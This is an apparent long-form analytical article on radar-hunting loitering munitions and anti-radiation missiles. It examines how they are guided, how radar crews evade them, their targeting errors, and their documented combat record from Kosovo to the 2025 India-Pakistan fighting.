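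If the radar stops transmitting, the operator can search along the last measured bearing. An error of one degree either way leaves a strip about 350 metres wide to search at a distance of 10 km, and the distance may also be uncertain. Recently used electronics and a running generator are warm, so an infrared camera should find them more easily. Cloud, a good camouflage net or a crew that drives off at once can still make the search fail.

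According to The Aviationist, the Mini Harpy's autonomous mode is for transmitting radars. Against a silent target, an operator has to guide the munition by camera. The operator can abort the attack in both cases. If this is right, switching off a radar doesn't protect its crew from the Mini Harpy as it would from a Harpy, but a person then has to look at the target before the munition can attack.

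IAI's brochure does not specify which targets the munition can engage automatically. It advertises "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets "of all types", which could include those that emit no radar signal, but it also lists a "man in the loop" to avoid collateral damage among its highlights.

The Mini Harpy's short endurance makes its camera more useful. Janes reported that IAI claimed 120 minutes of endurance when it announced the weapon in February 2019. The company's product page lists at least 80 minutes, and the September 2025 brochure lists one hour. The advertised weight has risen from 45 to 50 kg, which may explain part of the drop. At the brochure's speed of 200 knots, the munition needs 16 minutes to reach its full range of 100 km, leaving at most about 45 minutes to search. A radar crew could keep its radar off for that long far more easily than for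 the nine hours of endurance IAI advertises for the Harpy.

### LUCAS: official statements and photographs

The Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS), built by the Arizona company SpektreWorks, is the American copy of the Shahed-136. An American official told TWZ that the military "got hold of an Iranian Shahed" and reverse-engineered it. US forces first used LUCAS in combat against Iran on 28 February 2026.

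Officials have confirmed little about how the LUCAS is guided. CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025), a statement from the American command for the region, says that the drones "are designed to operate autonomously". A spokesman added that they can work beyond line of sight, and an unnamed official told TWZ that the design allows "autonomous coordination" for swarm tactics. None of these statements specifies whether a LUCAS can choose a target, and a drone that flies unattended to coordinates also operates autonomously in the ordinary sense.

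CENTCOM's images show a square antenna on the rear of some of the drones, and a video said to come from Iraq in March 2026 shows a similar terminal hanging by a cord from a nearly intact LUCAS. An analyst wrote in OSMP, an online collection of munitions photographs, that the object "appears to be" an antenna for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. This is good evidence that some of the drones carry a satellite link, but it does not show which network the link used or whether an operator redirected any drone in flight.

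Reports are less clear about which network the drones use. Two sources told Reuters that developers had paired LUCAS with equipment from the satellite company Viasat and with Starlink or Starshield, SpaceX's network for government users. Reuters could not determine which systems the military was using over Iran, according to The New Arab's *US debuts suicide drone in Iran after fast-tracked Pentagon procurement* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that its terms forbid commercial Starlink terminals on weapons and that Starshield is separate. According to the OSMP note, this amounts to a claim that LUCAS uses only Starshield, which goes a little further than what Musk wrote. In May, Reuters reported a dispute over what the Pentagon paid SpaceX to connect the drones. A Pentagon spokesman called the claims "not based in reality" but did not say how the drones communicate.

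Not every LUCAS needs its own satellite terminal. TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon's Ever-Growing Dependence* suggests that a few drones with satellite links could relay commands to the rest of a swarm by local radio, and that a drone sent to fixed coordinates could need no link. Both are reasonable inferences from the equipment, but they don't establish how American units fly LUCAS.

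SpektreWorks has released no detailed specifications for LUCAS, so the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* infers even its range from the company's similar target drone, the FLM 136. TWZ gives that drone a range of 444 miles, a cruising speed of 74 knots and an endurance of six hours. Six hours at 74 knots is 444 nautical miles, so the range is probably in nautical miles, or about 820 km.

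In May 2026, Shield AI announced that the Pentagon had chosen its Hivemind software for LUCAS, with a demonstration planned for the autumn. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the drones will "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", with one operator commanding the whole swarm. In the announcement, Shield AI mentions rerouting and avoiding obstacles but does not say who selects the targets.

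That question will matter more if the US Army carries out the plans described in *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). The Army wants to use such drones against enemy warships and ballistic missiles in the Pacific and Europe. Ships and truck-mounted missiles can move during the hours a drone is in flight, so it would need updated coordinates, an operator or its own seeker.

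### The Geran: evidence from wreckage

The Geran has changed more than LUCAS, and investigators have far more Geran wreckage to examine. Wreckage shows which parts a drone carried and sometimes when the factory fitted them, but it is weaker evidence of what the parts were for.

In November 2023, a Geran came down in Ukraine with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin. Ukrainian analysts thought it might be reporting its position over Ukraine's own phone network. If the reports stopped early, the Russians could infer that air defences had shot the drone down there and route later drones around that area. The theory gained support when the modems became standard. In early 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a regular version with two modems and both Russian and Ukrainian SIM cards, and CSIS says almost all Gerans carried it by June. A Starlink terminal reportedly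 found on another Geran in September 2024 never became standard equipment.

The larger change came in the summer of 2025, when Russia began fitting Geran drones with Chinese mesh radios. Each drone relays signals for the others, so a command can pass from drone to drone to reach one deep inside Ukraine. If a drone in the chain goes down, the signal can take another path, provided enough others are nearby. By early 2026 all series of the Geran carried these radios, according to CSIS, and observers had seen some drones flying in circles, apparently to act as relays.

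Investigators have also found cameras in Gerans, ranging from cheap security models to an infrared unit with a laser rangefinder and built-in image-recognition software. With only a mesh radio, an operator could send the drone new coordinates but could not see what was there. With a camera as well, the operator can watch live video, look for a target and redirect the drone. That makes the Geran a loitering munition in the strict sense, which the original Shahed-136 was not. CSIS concludes that the Geran has become a "remotely-piloted strike aircraft", but does not say what share carry cameras.

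Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser on electronic warfare, reported in July 2026 that Russian operators were using the mesh network to redirect Geran-2s onto moving vehicles and trains. Aris, who relayed the report, adds that Ukrainian manufacturers were already testing ways to disrupt the network, but gives no date for their wider use. Russia has also introduced the jet-powered Geran-4, which has a top speed of about 500 km/h. At that speed a drone covers its last kilometre in about seven seconds, leaving an operator very little time to recognise a mistake.

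## How can a radar crew defeat the munition, and how does radar homing hit the wrong thing?

Most of a radar crew's defences involve choosing when to transmit and from where. Crews developed these methods against anti-radiation missiles, and several work less well against a drone that can wait. But crews also have a much better chance of shooting down a drone than a missile.

### The crew's options

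A crew that switches off its radar has to keep it off for a few minutes to outlast a HARM, but for up to nine hours to outlast a Harpy, if IAI's figure is right.

Crews can also transmit in short bursts. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, Serb crews switched on for 20 seconds and then shut down, according to an American commander quoted in *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (Lambeth, 2002). In 20 seconds, a HARM at its average speed covers about 6.6 km, while a Harpy at top speed covers about 1 km. A single burst is therefore safer against the drone than against the missile, but the drone will still be flying when the next burst comes. If it followed the last bearing for ten minutes between bursts, it could fly 30 km closer, though IAI's public descriptions don't mention whether the Harpy does this.

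Short bursts also suit a search radar better than a fire-control radar. The SA-6, a Soviet-made mobile missile system that Serbia used, needs its radar to illuminate the aircraft throughout the missile's flight, so a crew that wants a good chance of a hit has to keep transmitting until the missile arrives.

Moving helps too. Serb SA-6 crews fired and then left before NATO could respond, according to the US Air Force Materiel Command. A missile heading for the radar's old position then misses it. Moving helps less against a Harpy, because the new position may still be inside its patrol area. A crew that drives for half an hour at 30 km/h gets 15 km away, and a Harpy can cover that distance in five minutes once the radar comes back on.

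A decoy emitter imitates the radar's signal from another location. A good one works against both weapons, since each destroys itself on whatever it hits. The drone is harder to keep deceiving because it loiters for hours. The decoy has to transmit all that time, and software could in principle reject a "radar" that never pauses or moves.

Decoys can also mislead the seeker. From 10 km away, two transmitters 200 m apart are separated by only about one degree, and a seeker that cannot tell them apart will steer for a point between them. From 1 km away, they are 11 degrees apart. A HARM that tells them apart at that distance has about three seconds left to turn towards one of them, while a Harpy has about twenty because it flies more slowly.

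A drone's radar seeker cannot home on a battery that uses only passive sensors, which transmit nothing, no matter how long the drone circles. Some Serb crews tracked aircraft optically. Others, Lambeth writes, could aim without an active radar nearby by using data sent over buried landlines from radars elsewhere in the country. But optical sensors work badly in cloud, and the landline method still requires a radar to transmit somewhere. The Serbs had an unusual advantage in using landlines because NATO never gave its air commanders political clearance to attack the most troublesome early-warning radars, which were in Montenegro.

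The defenders also have hours to shoot down a loitering drone. The Harpy's published top speed is about that of a light aircraft, slow enough for guns and shoulder-fired missiles to hit, whereas a HARM can approach twice the speed of sound. Finding the drone is harder than hitting it, because a crew that searches with its own radar transmits the signal that the seeker is programmed to match. The crew therefore needs cameras, lookouts or a radar outside the seeker's frequency range. It may also face dozens of drones at once.

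A radar crew that shoots at a suspected anti-radiation weapon risks hitting a friendly aircraft. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were supposed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriots fired at coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three aircrew, and in one case the system had classified the aircraft as an attacking anti-radiation missile.

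### Why a silent radar counts as suppressed

While a radar stays off during an air raid, the attacking pilots are about as safe from the missiles it guides as they would be if it had been destroyed. But the crew can switch it back on in seconds, so the radar stays suppressed only as long as they believe the threat is still there.

The American-led coalition suppressed Iraq's radars very effectively in 1991. Its sensors logged nearly 100 Iraqi radar emissions in the first four hours, and its aircraft fired more than 500 HARMs in the first day. By the sixth day, Lambeth reports, radar emissions from Iraq's air defences had fallen by 95%. The coalition then took advantage of this to destroy air defences with ordinary bombs, cluster bombs and Maverick missiles, none of which needed a radar signal.

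A force that relied on Harpys would have to keep replacing them. The Kosovo campaign lasted 78 days, or 1,872 hours. Keeping one Harpy over one patrol area throughout would use up at least 208 drones at nine hours each, even if no radar ever came on, because a Harpy that finds nothing destroys itself. A battery's 54 drones would last about 20 days. An attacker would more likely save them for the hours around its own raids. It might also convince the radar crew that drones were overhead when there were none, which would suppress the radar without using up any drones until the crew found out.

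### Kosovo, 1999

Unlike the Iraqis, the Serbs dispersed their batteries before NATO's first strikes and transmitted sparingly. Lambeth traces these tactics to the no-fly zones that American and allied aircraft had patrolled over Iraq since the Gulf War. NATO wanted to neutralise an estimated 16 fire-control radars for the SA-3, an older Soviet missile, and 25 for the SA-6.

NATO aircraft fired at least 743 HARMs. In the campaign's final week, NATO spokesmen could confirm the destruction of only three of Serbia's approximately 25 mobile SA-6 batteries. (These are batteries, each of which has several launchers, so the figure is not a count of launchers.)

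Dividing one number by the other would not give a hit rate. Well over half the HARM launches were pre-emptive, meaning that aircrews fired before a target radar came on so that a missile would already be in the air if it did. Such a missile may have kept a radar silent even if it hit nothing. Many HARMs were also fired at other kinds of radar. Aircraft with laser-guided and cluster bombs hunted the batteries too, so a HARM did not necessarily destroy any of the three. Some damage probably also went unconfirmed.

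Aircraft losses are a better measure of how well suppression worked. The Serbs reportedly fired more than 800 surface-to-air missiles, including 477 SA-6s, and shot down two aircraft, a stealth F-117 and an F-16. Electronic jamming, towed decoys and evasive flying helped keep losses low, as did the Serb crews' reluctance to use their radars. They launched most of the missiles from fixed sites without radar guidance.

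Even so, the surviving batteries forced NATO to keep valuable surveillance aircraft in less useful orbits, out of the missiles' reach, and to assign more flights than usual to suppression. NATO's fighters also stayed above 15,000 feet for most of the campaign, but mainly to avoid guns and shoulder-fired missiles, which anti-radiation weapons often cannot find.

The NATO air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Short, said afterward that the Serb crews "were going to try to survive". Lambeth suggests that they could put survival first because NATO had little success against Serb troops and other mobile targets on the ground. If aircraft had been killing large numbers of soldiers, the army's leaders would have demanded that the batteries fight, and more radars would have come on. Similarly, a crew's willingness to wait out a loitering munition for nine hours depends on what the enemy is bombing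 in the meantime.

Harpys would probably have kept Serb radars silent for longer without destroying many more of them. They would still have reacted too slowly to protect aircraft from a missile launch. Lambeth cites a report that supporting F-16s could not detect an impending launch and fire a HARM before the Serb missile reached the aircraft they were protecting, and a Harpy 5 km from the battery would need more than a minute and a half to arrive. But Harpys could have threatened the radars between raids, when the F-16s had left. Many of the drones would have been within reach of the guns and small missiles that NATO's pilots avoided, since the Harpy NG's published altitude is 15,000 feet, the bottom of the pilots' safe zone.

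### What anti-radiation missiles have hit by mistake

There is little public information about what Harpys have hit by mistake. The HARM homes in on radar in the same basic way and has a longer public record, so its errors are the closest evidence.

The deadliest case described here happened in Kuwait on the evening of 23 February 1991, when a missile struck an American Q-36, a radar that tracks incoming shells to locate the guns that fired them. The strike killed one Marine and wounded another. The artillery regiment's log, published by the U.S. Marine Corps as *11th Marines Summary of Significant Events* (1996), describes the weapon only as "what was believed to be a friendly HARM", but two official Marine Corps histories are more definite. *With the 1st Marine Division in Desert Shield and Desert Storm* identifies the weapon as a HARM that homed in on the radar's transmission, and *With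 the I Marine Expeditionary Force in Desert Shield and Desert Storm* calls the strike a fratricide.

This radar was the wrong target because it was friendly and did not belong to an air-defence system. Afterwards the Marines tried to work out which frequencies their radars used, to prevent another attack. That helps only if friendly and enemy signals differ. They may not in a war between countries like Ukraine and Russia, which have both operated Soviet-designed air-defence radars.

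A seeker can also switch to the wrong emitter after a crew fires at a real threat. The War Zone's *The Time A F-4G Wild Weasel’s Anti-Radiation Missile Blew Apart A B-52’s Tail* describes a HARM from the same war that locked on to an American bomber's radar. The evidence is weaker than for the Marine case. Accounts differ on whether the missile homed on the tail-gun radar or the missile-warning radar, and some blame the crew that fired it.

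In April 1999, a Yugoslav radar locked on to a NATO jet, and the pilot fired a HARM in self-defence. "After the ground radar was turned off, the missile strayed from its target," NATO's spokesman said in CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*. It destroyed an empty house in a suburb of Sofia, the Bulgarian capital, at least 30 miles beyond the border. Nobody was hurt. A HARM's inertial navigation is supposed to keep it heading for a radar that has gone silent, and the spokesman did not explain why it failed.

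Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* speculated that the Yugoslavs had provoked the shot near the border and then deliberately switched off their radar. In a written answer to Parliament in June (Hansard, 1999), the British government said that six missiles had fallen in Bulgaria and that NATO admitted five came from its aircraft. It did not specify the types of missile.

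In a similar accident on 26 September 2022, a HARM hit the top floor of an apartment block in the Ukrainian-held city of Kramatorsk and wounded three civilians. New York Times reporters identified the missile from a part number on a fragment, in an investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *A U.S.-made missile went astray in Ukraine, injuring civilians*. The cause of this accident is less clear. The missile may have found no enemy radar and flown on until it ran out of fuel, or it may have malfunctioned.

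In Iraq on 24 March 2003, people chose the wrong target before launch. An American F-16 fired a HARM at a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf after the battery's radar locked on to the jet, AP reported the next day. The missile damaged the radar. Nobody was killed or injured, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

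The Defense Science Board found that the Americans believed the battery was an enemy missile system. The seeker apparently worked as intended and guided the missile to the radar. The Board complained more broadly that, in this incident and the two in which Patriots had fired at coalition aircraft, information did not pass reliably between the systems that were supposed to share it.

These cases are not enough to calculate an error rate, even though the number of HARMs fired in some wars is known. They came to light because the missiles hit the attacker's own forces, a neutral country or a city under friendly control, where someone could examine the damage and had a reason to report it. A missile strike on a house deep in Serbia or Iraq was less likely to be documented this way.

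### Which of these errors would a loitering munition reduce?

The Harpy should reduce errors caused by a lost radar signal more than other errors, because it can break off its dive if it is still high enough, and later crash in its designated area if its navigation works. A HARM missile that strays comes down within about a hundred kilometres, but a drone with nine hours of fuel and a navigation fault could fly more than 1,000 km.

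Some mistakes before launch should also become rarer. The pilots who fired the missiles at Sofia and Najaf believed a battery was about to shoot at them. A Harpy has no one on board, so nobody has to fire it in self-defence, and its planners may have hours to check friendly positions. But a planning mistake can do more damage. The F-16 pilot's misidentification sent one missile at one radar, whereas a wrong entry in a target profile goes into every drone the crew programs with it, which could mean all 54 in a battery.

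The wrong-emitter problem probably gets worse with a drone that searches for longer, because it is exposed to more signals, possibly including those of civilian radars. If, for illustration, a seeker had a one in a thousand chance of accepting a wrong signal each minute, the risk would be 0.3% over a three-minute flight and 42% over nine hours. The real rate is unknown, and a Harpy's could be lower than a HARM's because the drone has time to observe several sweeps of a radar before it attacks. A camera like the Mini Harpy's would help more, if someone checks the image.

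A Harpy also puts friendly radars in more danger than a HARM does, because planners need to know where those radars will be for the rest of the day, while aircrew launching a HARM need to know only for the next few minutes. On the evening the missile hit the Q-36, the Marines' artillery had just moved across the border into Kuwait. If a unit like that drives into a drone's patrol area after launch, an operator with a datalink could call the drone off, but only if someone reports the move in time.

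## What have these weapons achieved in combat?

The best-documented attack on radars with loitering munitions took place in May 2025, when India sent what were probably Harpys and Harops against Pakistan's air defences. At least one drone damaged something near Lahore, probably a radar, and Pakistani accounts suggest that other crews switched off their radars while drones were overhead. The two governments disagree about nearly everything else, and some of India's statements are inconsistent.

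### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups. It did not attack Pakistan's air defences first. India's Press Information Bureau stressed in *PAKISTAN'S BID TO ESCALATE NEGATED* (2025) that the strikes had spared Pakistani military establishments. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets that night. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a working paper by the political scientist Christopher Clary, found evidence for up to four.

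The following night, according to India, Pakistan launched drones and missiles at 15 places in northern and western India. Pakistan's military denied it. India responded on the morning of 8 May with drone attacks on Pakistani air-defence radars, and attacked air-defence sites with more drones the next night. On 10 May, India hit air bases across Pakistan with cruise missiles and other long-range weapons, and the two countries announced a ceasefire that day.

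*Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (Ladwig, 2026) reconstructs the campaign, which India calls Operation Sindoor, from official statements, press reports and other people's analyses of debris and satellite images. Ladwig, who teaches at King's College London, relies heavily on Clary's account of the drone attacks, so their agreement on these attacks is not independent confirmation.

Ladwig writes that Pakistani officials reported activity at roughly eleven sites on the morning of 8 May and acknowledged four wounded soldiers and partial damage to a radar. According to Clary, Pakistani sources reported either an attack or the interception of a drone at each of these sites, so India did not necessarily hit anything at most of them.

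The radar damage is also uncertain. In Dawn's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan* (2025), Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, said that one drone had partially engaged "a military target near Lahore", injuring four soldiers and causing "partial damage to an equipment". He did not identify the equipment. India said it had neutralised an air-defence radar in Lahore, and both accounts may describe damage to the same radar. Pakistan had no obvious reason to invent a hit on its own forces, so something was very probably damaged, most likely a radar.

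Chaudhry also reported that the drones had killed one civilian and injured another at Miano, in the southern province of Sindh, where he said Pakistani forces had brought down a drone. The civilian may therefore have died because a drone attacked the wrong target, because a damaged drone fell with its warhead still live, or because of the defenders' fire. Neither Ladwig nor Clary could say which. Far more civilians, roughly 50 by Ladwig's count, died in the shelling and shooting along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir.

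### How many drones got through?

Pakistan's count of drones shot down rose quickly. Chaudhry announced 12 at his briefing on 8 May, and the military raised this to 25 the same day, calling all of them Harops. It claimed another 48 between that evening and midday on 9 May. By then its total was 77, according to Arab News' *Pakistan says India sending drones to detect location of weapons system* (2025).

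Ahmad (2026), writing for a Pakistani think tank, says India launched 78 attack drones in the first two days. If both figures are right, Pakistan shot down every drone except the one that got through near Lahore. That would be an extraordinary result for any air defence, and the close match between the figures is a little suspicious. India claimed to have disabled a second radar on the night of 8–9 May. Even if India's two claims and Pakistan's launch figure are correct, only about one drone in 39 disabled a radar, though others could have hit different equipment.

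Clary found "overwhelming evidence" in videos and debris that the first attack happened, but much less evidence for the second round. The debris photographs don't confirm the number of interceptions. Some of the wreckage came from Banshees, British-made target drones that India probably flew as decoys, so Pakistani gunners may have been shooting at aircraft meant to draw their fire. A Harpy also destroys itself if it finds no radar, and a gun crew that had been firing at it could honestly mistake this for a kill.

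Photographs of debris also tend to over-represent failures, because a drone that crashes in a field is easier for villagers to photograph than one that hits a radar inside a military site. Satellite images released by the attacker have the opposite bias, because the attacker picks sites where its weapons worked.

### Testing India's claim

*Operation SINDOOR*, published by the Indian government's Press Information Bureau on 14 May 2025, described loitering munitions as "each finding and destroying high-value targets, including enemy radar and missile systems". If "each" means every munition India launched, the claim is false by the government's own account.

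Five days earlier, Wing Commander Vyomika Singh had told an official briefing that India launched armed drones at four Pakistani air-defence sites overnight and that "one of the drones was able to destroy an AD radar" (Consulate General of India, Hong Kong, *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR (May 09, 2025)*, 2025). Attacking four sites takes at least four drones, so at most a quarter of them destroyed a radar. Some of the others may have hit launchers or vehicles, but Singh did not claim this.

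The sentence about loitering munitions may refer only to those used on the night of 10 May, since it follows one about the air bases at Nur Khan and Rahim Yar Khan, which India struck that night. Singh's statement on 9 May would not contradict this narrower claim, but the claim would still be improbable, and the government offered no evidence for it. In the Embassy of India, Hanoi's *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR (May 10, 2025)* (2025), Singh credited the strikes on Rahim Yar Khan and Chaklala, another name for Nur Khan, to weapons launched from fighter aircraft.

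The 14 May document is not very reliable in other respects either. It states that India made all its strikes "without loss of Indian assets", but Ladwig writes that images and open-source analysis suggested the loss of at least two Indian fighters. The document's main purpose was to celebrate India's arms industry, so its praise for loitering munitions is a bit awkward, because the debris suggested that they were Israeli designs.

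India's later totals cover every weapon it used. In August 2025 the head of the air force, Air Chief Marshal A. P. Singh, counted at least six radars and two surface-to-air missile systems, at Lahore and Okara, according to Rediff's *6 Pak aircraft shot down in Operation Sindoor* (2025). The Statesman's *IAF Chief* reports that at a later press conference he spoke of radars in at least four places and one destroyed missile system. Six radars could well stand in four places, and his first count of missile systems may have included some that were damaged but not destroyed. Still, the lower figures are safer to quote.

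He also listed command centres at Murid and Chaklala. India had attributed the strikes on both to fighter aircraft. So although loitering munitions are supposed to be useful against command posts, India did not publicly credit them with hitting one.

### Which weapon hit which radar?

The clearest satellite evidence concerns four sites that India attacked somewhat later than Lahore. *Damage Assessment of Indian Strikes on Pakistani Air Force Infrastructure* (2025), dated 11 May, concludes that the radars at all four were probably out of action, but does not identify the weapons. Because the assessment is unsigned, it deserves less trust than the official briefings on basic facts such as dates, but the damage it describes is broadly consistent with what Ladwig reports for Chunian, Pasrur and Sukkur.

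| Radar site | Reported damage | Weapon credited |
|---|---|---|
| Lahore | "Neutralised" (India); unspecified equipment partially damaged (Pakistan) | Drone (Pakistan) |
| Chunian | Radar site apparently destroyed, building next to it damaged | Loitering munitions (Ladwig); weapons launched from fighters (Indian briefing) |
| Pasrur | Radar structure visibly damaged | Loitering munitions (Ladwig); "precision munitions" (Indian briefing) |
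| Sukkur | Radar heavily damaged, attached buildings also hit | Weapons launched from fighters (Indian briefing) |
| Arifwala | Moderate damage near the radar dome | None named |

Chunian and Pasrur are the important cases. According to The Wire's summary of a January 2026 study of the air war by the Swiss military historian Adrien Fontanellaz, Harops and Harpys neutralised at least two early-warning radars there between 7 and 9 May. Ladwig also credits loitering munitions.

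But at the 10 May briefing, Indian officers said fighters had attacked Chunian. Vayu Aerospace's *OPERATION SINDOOR (11 & 12 May 2025)* (2025) quotes Air Marshal A. K. Bharti listing Chunian and Pasrur among 11 bases that India attacked within three hours on the night of 9–10 May.

Both accounts could be true. Drones may have damaged the antennas first, and heavier weapons may have destroyed them a day or two later. An image taken after 10 May shows the combined damage. The damage at Chunian extended to a neighbouring building, which seems like a lot for a warhead as small as the Harpy's, while the damage at Pasrur would fit a small warhead better. This is a guess from the scale of the damage, and only dated images from before the final night could confirm it.

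Fontanellaz's independence is also open to some question. Swarajya, an Indian magazine, presented his study as an independent assessment, but in May 2026 he contributed to *When Strategy Met Geopolitics*, a joint publication with an Indian air-power institute that commemorates the operation's first anniversary (Naik and Fontanellaz, 2026). This doesn't make his findings wrong, and the study also credits Pakistan with a tactical victory on the first night, which Indian officials were reluctant to do.

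Satellite images can miss successful drone strikes too. An antenna ruined by fragments may still look intact from orbit, whereas collapsed hangars and holes in runways are much easier to see. The Washington Post's analysis of more than two dozen images and videos, reprinted in the Daily Excelsior as *Indian strikes damage Pak Army Infrastructure*, found heavy damage to three hangars, two runways and two mobile buildings. The strongest public evidence therefore concerns targets suited to a larger weapon.

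India itself released some of the satellite images of the radar sites. bne IntelliNews' *India releases satellite imagery confirming strikes hit key Pakistani military installations* (2025) reports that the government presented its images as evidence of hits on eight air bases and two radar sites. The air chief later gave a higher count of radar sites hit. India may have had no good images of the others or may not have wanted to publish them.

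### Harpys or Harops?

India has been vague about which munitions it used. An Indian analysis from that month, SSPC (2025), noted that official sources had not confirmed any system and that claims about Harpys and Harops came from press reports. The Indian news agency ANI reported Harpys, while Pakistan's military reported Harops. Clary found debris consistent with both, so India may have used a mixture.

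The Harpy NG and the Harop share an airframe, so it is hard to tell them apart from a photograph of a broken wing. An investigator would need to find the radar seeker or the cameras, which the explosion may have destroyed. Which weapon was used bears on whether an operator had to approve each attack.

Even confirming that a drone was a Harop would not show how India used it. Dawn's *India's 'Israeli drone' gamble* describes the Harop as able to operate either fully autonomously or with a human in the loop, which goes further than IAI's presentation. Quwa's *2025 Indian-Pakistani Conflict* (2025), from a website that covers Pakistani defence, cites an unnamed military source who said that India had equipped some Harops to record radar signals and send them back, so that other weapons could attack the radars later. If so, those Harops were partly scouts, and the decision to strike would have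 come afterwards.

There is only weak evidence about whether the drones relied on operators or homed on radars by themselves. The News' *How Pakistan thwarted India's attempt to destroy its air defences* (2025) quotes an anonymous Pakistani defence source as saying that the army brought down most of the drones by jamming them until they lost contact with their home base. Jamming a datalink can stop a drone that needs its operator, but it would not stop a Harpy that was homing on a radar without one. If the source is right, most of the drones probably depended on a radio link to their operators. But the source may have lumped together different kinds of jamming, including jamming of satellite navigation, and had an interest in making the defence sound clever.

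The second clue is the hit near Lahore. The same source claimed that Pakistan had shut down its air-defence radars while the drones were flying. If the equipment near Lahore was a radar and its crew had switched it off, the drone that hit it used a camera or stored coordinates rather than a radar seeker. A camera-guided Harop with an operator would be the obvious candidate. But a radar-homing Harpy could also have hit it if the crew switched the radar on at the wrong moment, or switched it off too late for the Harpy to abort its dive.

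### Did the attacks protect Indian aircraft?

If Pakistan did switch off its radars, India's drones partly achieved their purpose without hitting anything. The anonymous source described the shutdown as a trick that defeated the attack, because the gun crews could stay hidden and shoot at the drones as they approached. That may also be true, but the source did not say how long the radars stayed off.

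This admission is a little suspect. Many Pakistanis wanted to know how Indian drones had got so far into the country, and choosing to hold fire is a more comfortable explanation than failing to see them coming. Arab News reported that the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told parliament that the forces had held their fire to avoid revealing their positions, and had shot the drones down once they descended.

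It is harder to say whether the suppression helped India on 10 May. Ladwig thinks it gave Indian aircraft more freedom of action. India struck 11 bases that night, and Pakistan did not repeat its success of 7 May. Naik and Fontanellaz make a similar argument more enthusiastically.

The sequence fits that explanation, but it also fits others. Clary found no evidence that crewed aircraft ever crossed into the other country's airspace, so Indian pilots were launching long-range weapons from their own side of the border. India had also hit its targets on 7 May without any suppression. Suppression therefore mattered more for getting aircraft home than for getting missiles to their targets, and how much it helped depends on what had shot the aircraft down.

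Nobody has established that destroying Pakistani radars on the ground made Indian aircraft safer. An American official told Reuters that Chinese-made J-10 fighters had been involved in shooting down Indian aircraft. Some analysts suspect that Pakistani radar aircraft guided the fighters' missiles, in which case destroying ground radars would have helped only indirectly. A retired Indian general thought ground-launched HQ-9 missiles were the more likely cause of the losses, and the Harpy is well suited to attacking those. India also attacked a hangar for radar aircraft on 10 May, after the main wave of strikes had begun. Some of the improvement may have come from Indian pilots staying farther back.

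Pakistan seems to have tried the same approach with cheaper drones. According to Ladwig, Pakistan sent large numbers of them over India partly to make Indian crews switch on their radars, so that Pakistani receivers could locate the radars. India counted 300 to 400 drones on the second night, while Fontanellaz estimated about 600. India's defenders relied on optical sensors and guns where they could and used their radars sparingly.

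The source quoted by The News claimed that this method worked against an S-400, India's most advanced air-defence system, on the night of 9–10 May. Pakistan's YiHa-III drones supposedly located the system while it was firing at them, and a Pakistani fighter then destroyed its radar at Adampur with a missile. India denied losing the S-400, though it acknowledged limited damage at Adampur and three other air force stations. Clary found virtually no observable damage to Indian military sites after 7 May. Both governments claimed that their own drones had exposed the enemy's radars and that the enemy's drones had failed. The satellite images support India's version much better than Pakistan's, but mainly for 10 May, when India was also using cruise missiles.

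### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

The earlier war between Azerbaijan and Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh did more to make the Harop famous. Azerbaijan neutralised much of the Armenian air-defence network within weeks and went on to win, and many commentators credited drones.

Fontanellaz, in his half of the 2026 paper, argues that this was too simple. Azerbaijan combined loitering munitions with decoys, reconnaissance drones, armed drones that could return to base, electronic warfare, helicopters and long-range artillery. Its crewed aircraft also flew about 1,000 combat sorties. A decoy might prompt a crew to transmit, a reconnaissance drone might then find the battery, and artillery might destroy it, so it would be misleading to credit the result to any one of them.

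Azerbaijan's defence ministry published many videos of strikes during the war, some of them on air-defence vehicles. These are better evidence than a press release, because analysts can often identify the vehicle and sometimes the place. But a ministry has no reason to publish its misses, so the videos can't be used to work out a success rate. Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 drones filmed many of the strikes, including some that other weapons carried out, which made it easy to credit the wrong weapon. Footage from a loitering munition's own camera usually ends just before impact, so viewers need footage from a second camera to see what the munition did.

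### Radars at known locations

An attacker that knows a radar's location can hit it without a radar seeker. In March 2017, Conflict Armament Research reported that Yemen's Houthi movement had been flying Qasef-1 drones, which closely resembled an Iranian design, at the radars of the Saudi-led coalition's Patriot missile batteries. The Houthis reportedly programmed the drones with coordinates from open sources, aiming to knock out the radars and then fire ballistic missiles that the batteries could no longer intercept.

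Investigators examined captured drones, so the evidence for the weapon is good. The account of how the Houthis used it came from Emirati forces, who were fighting them. The tactic makes sense, but the account does not establish how many drones, if any, reached a Patriot radar.

Iran attacked American bases on a far larger scale after the United States and Israel resumed their air campaign against it on 28 February 2026. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American military sites in the Middle East, including radars, communications gear and air-defence equipment. This was far more than the American government had acknowledged.

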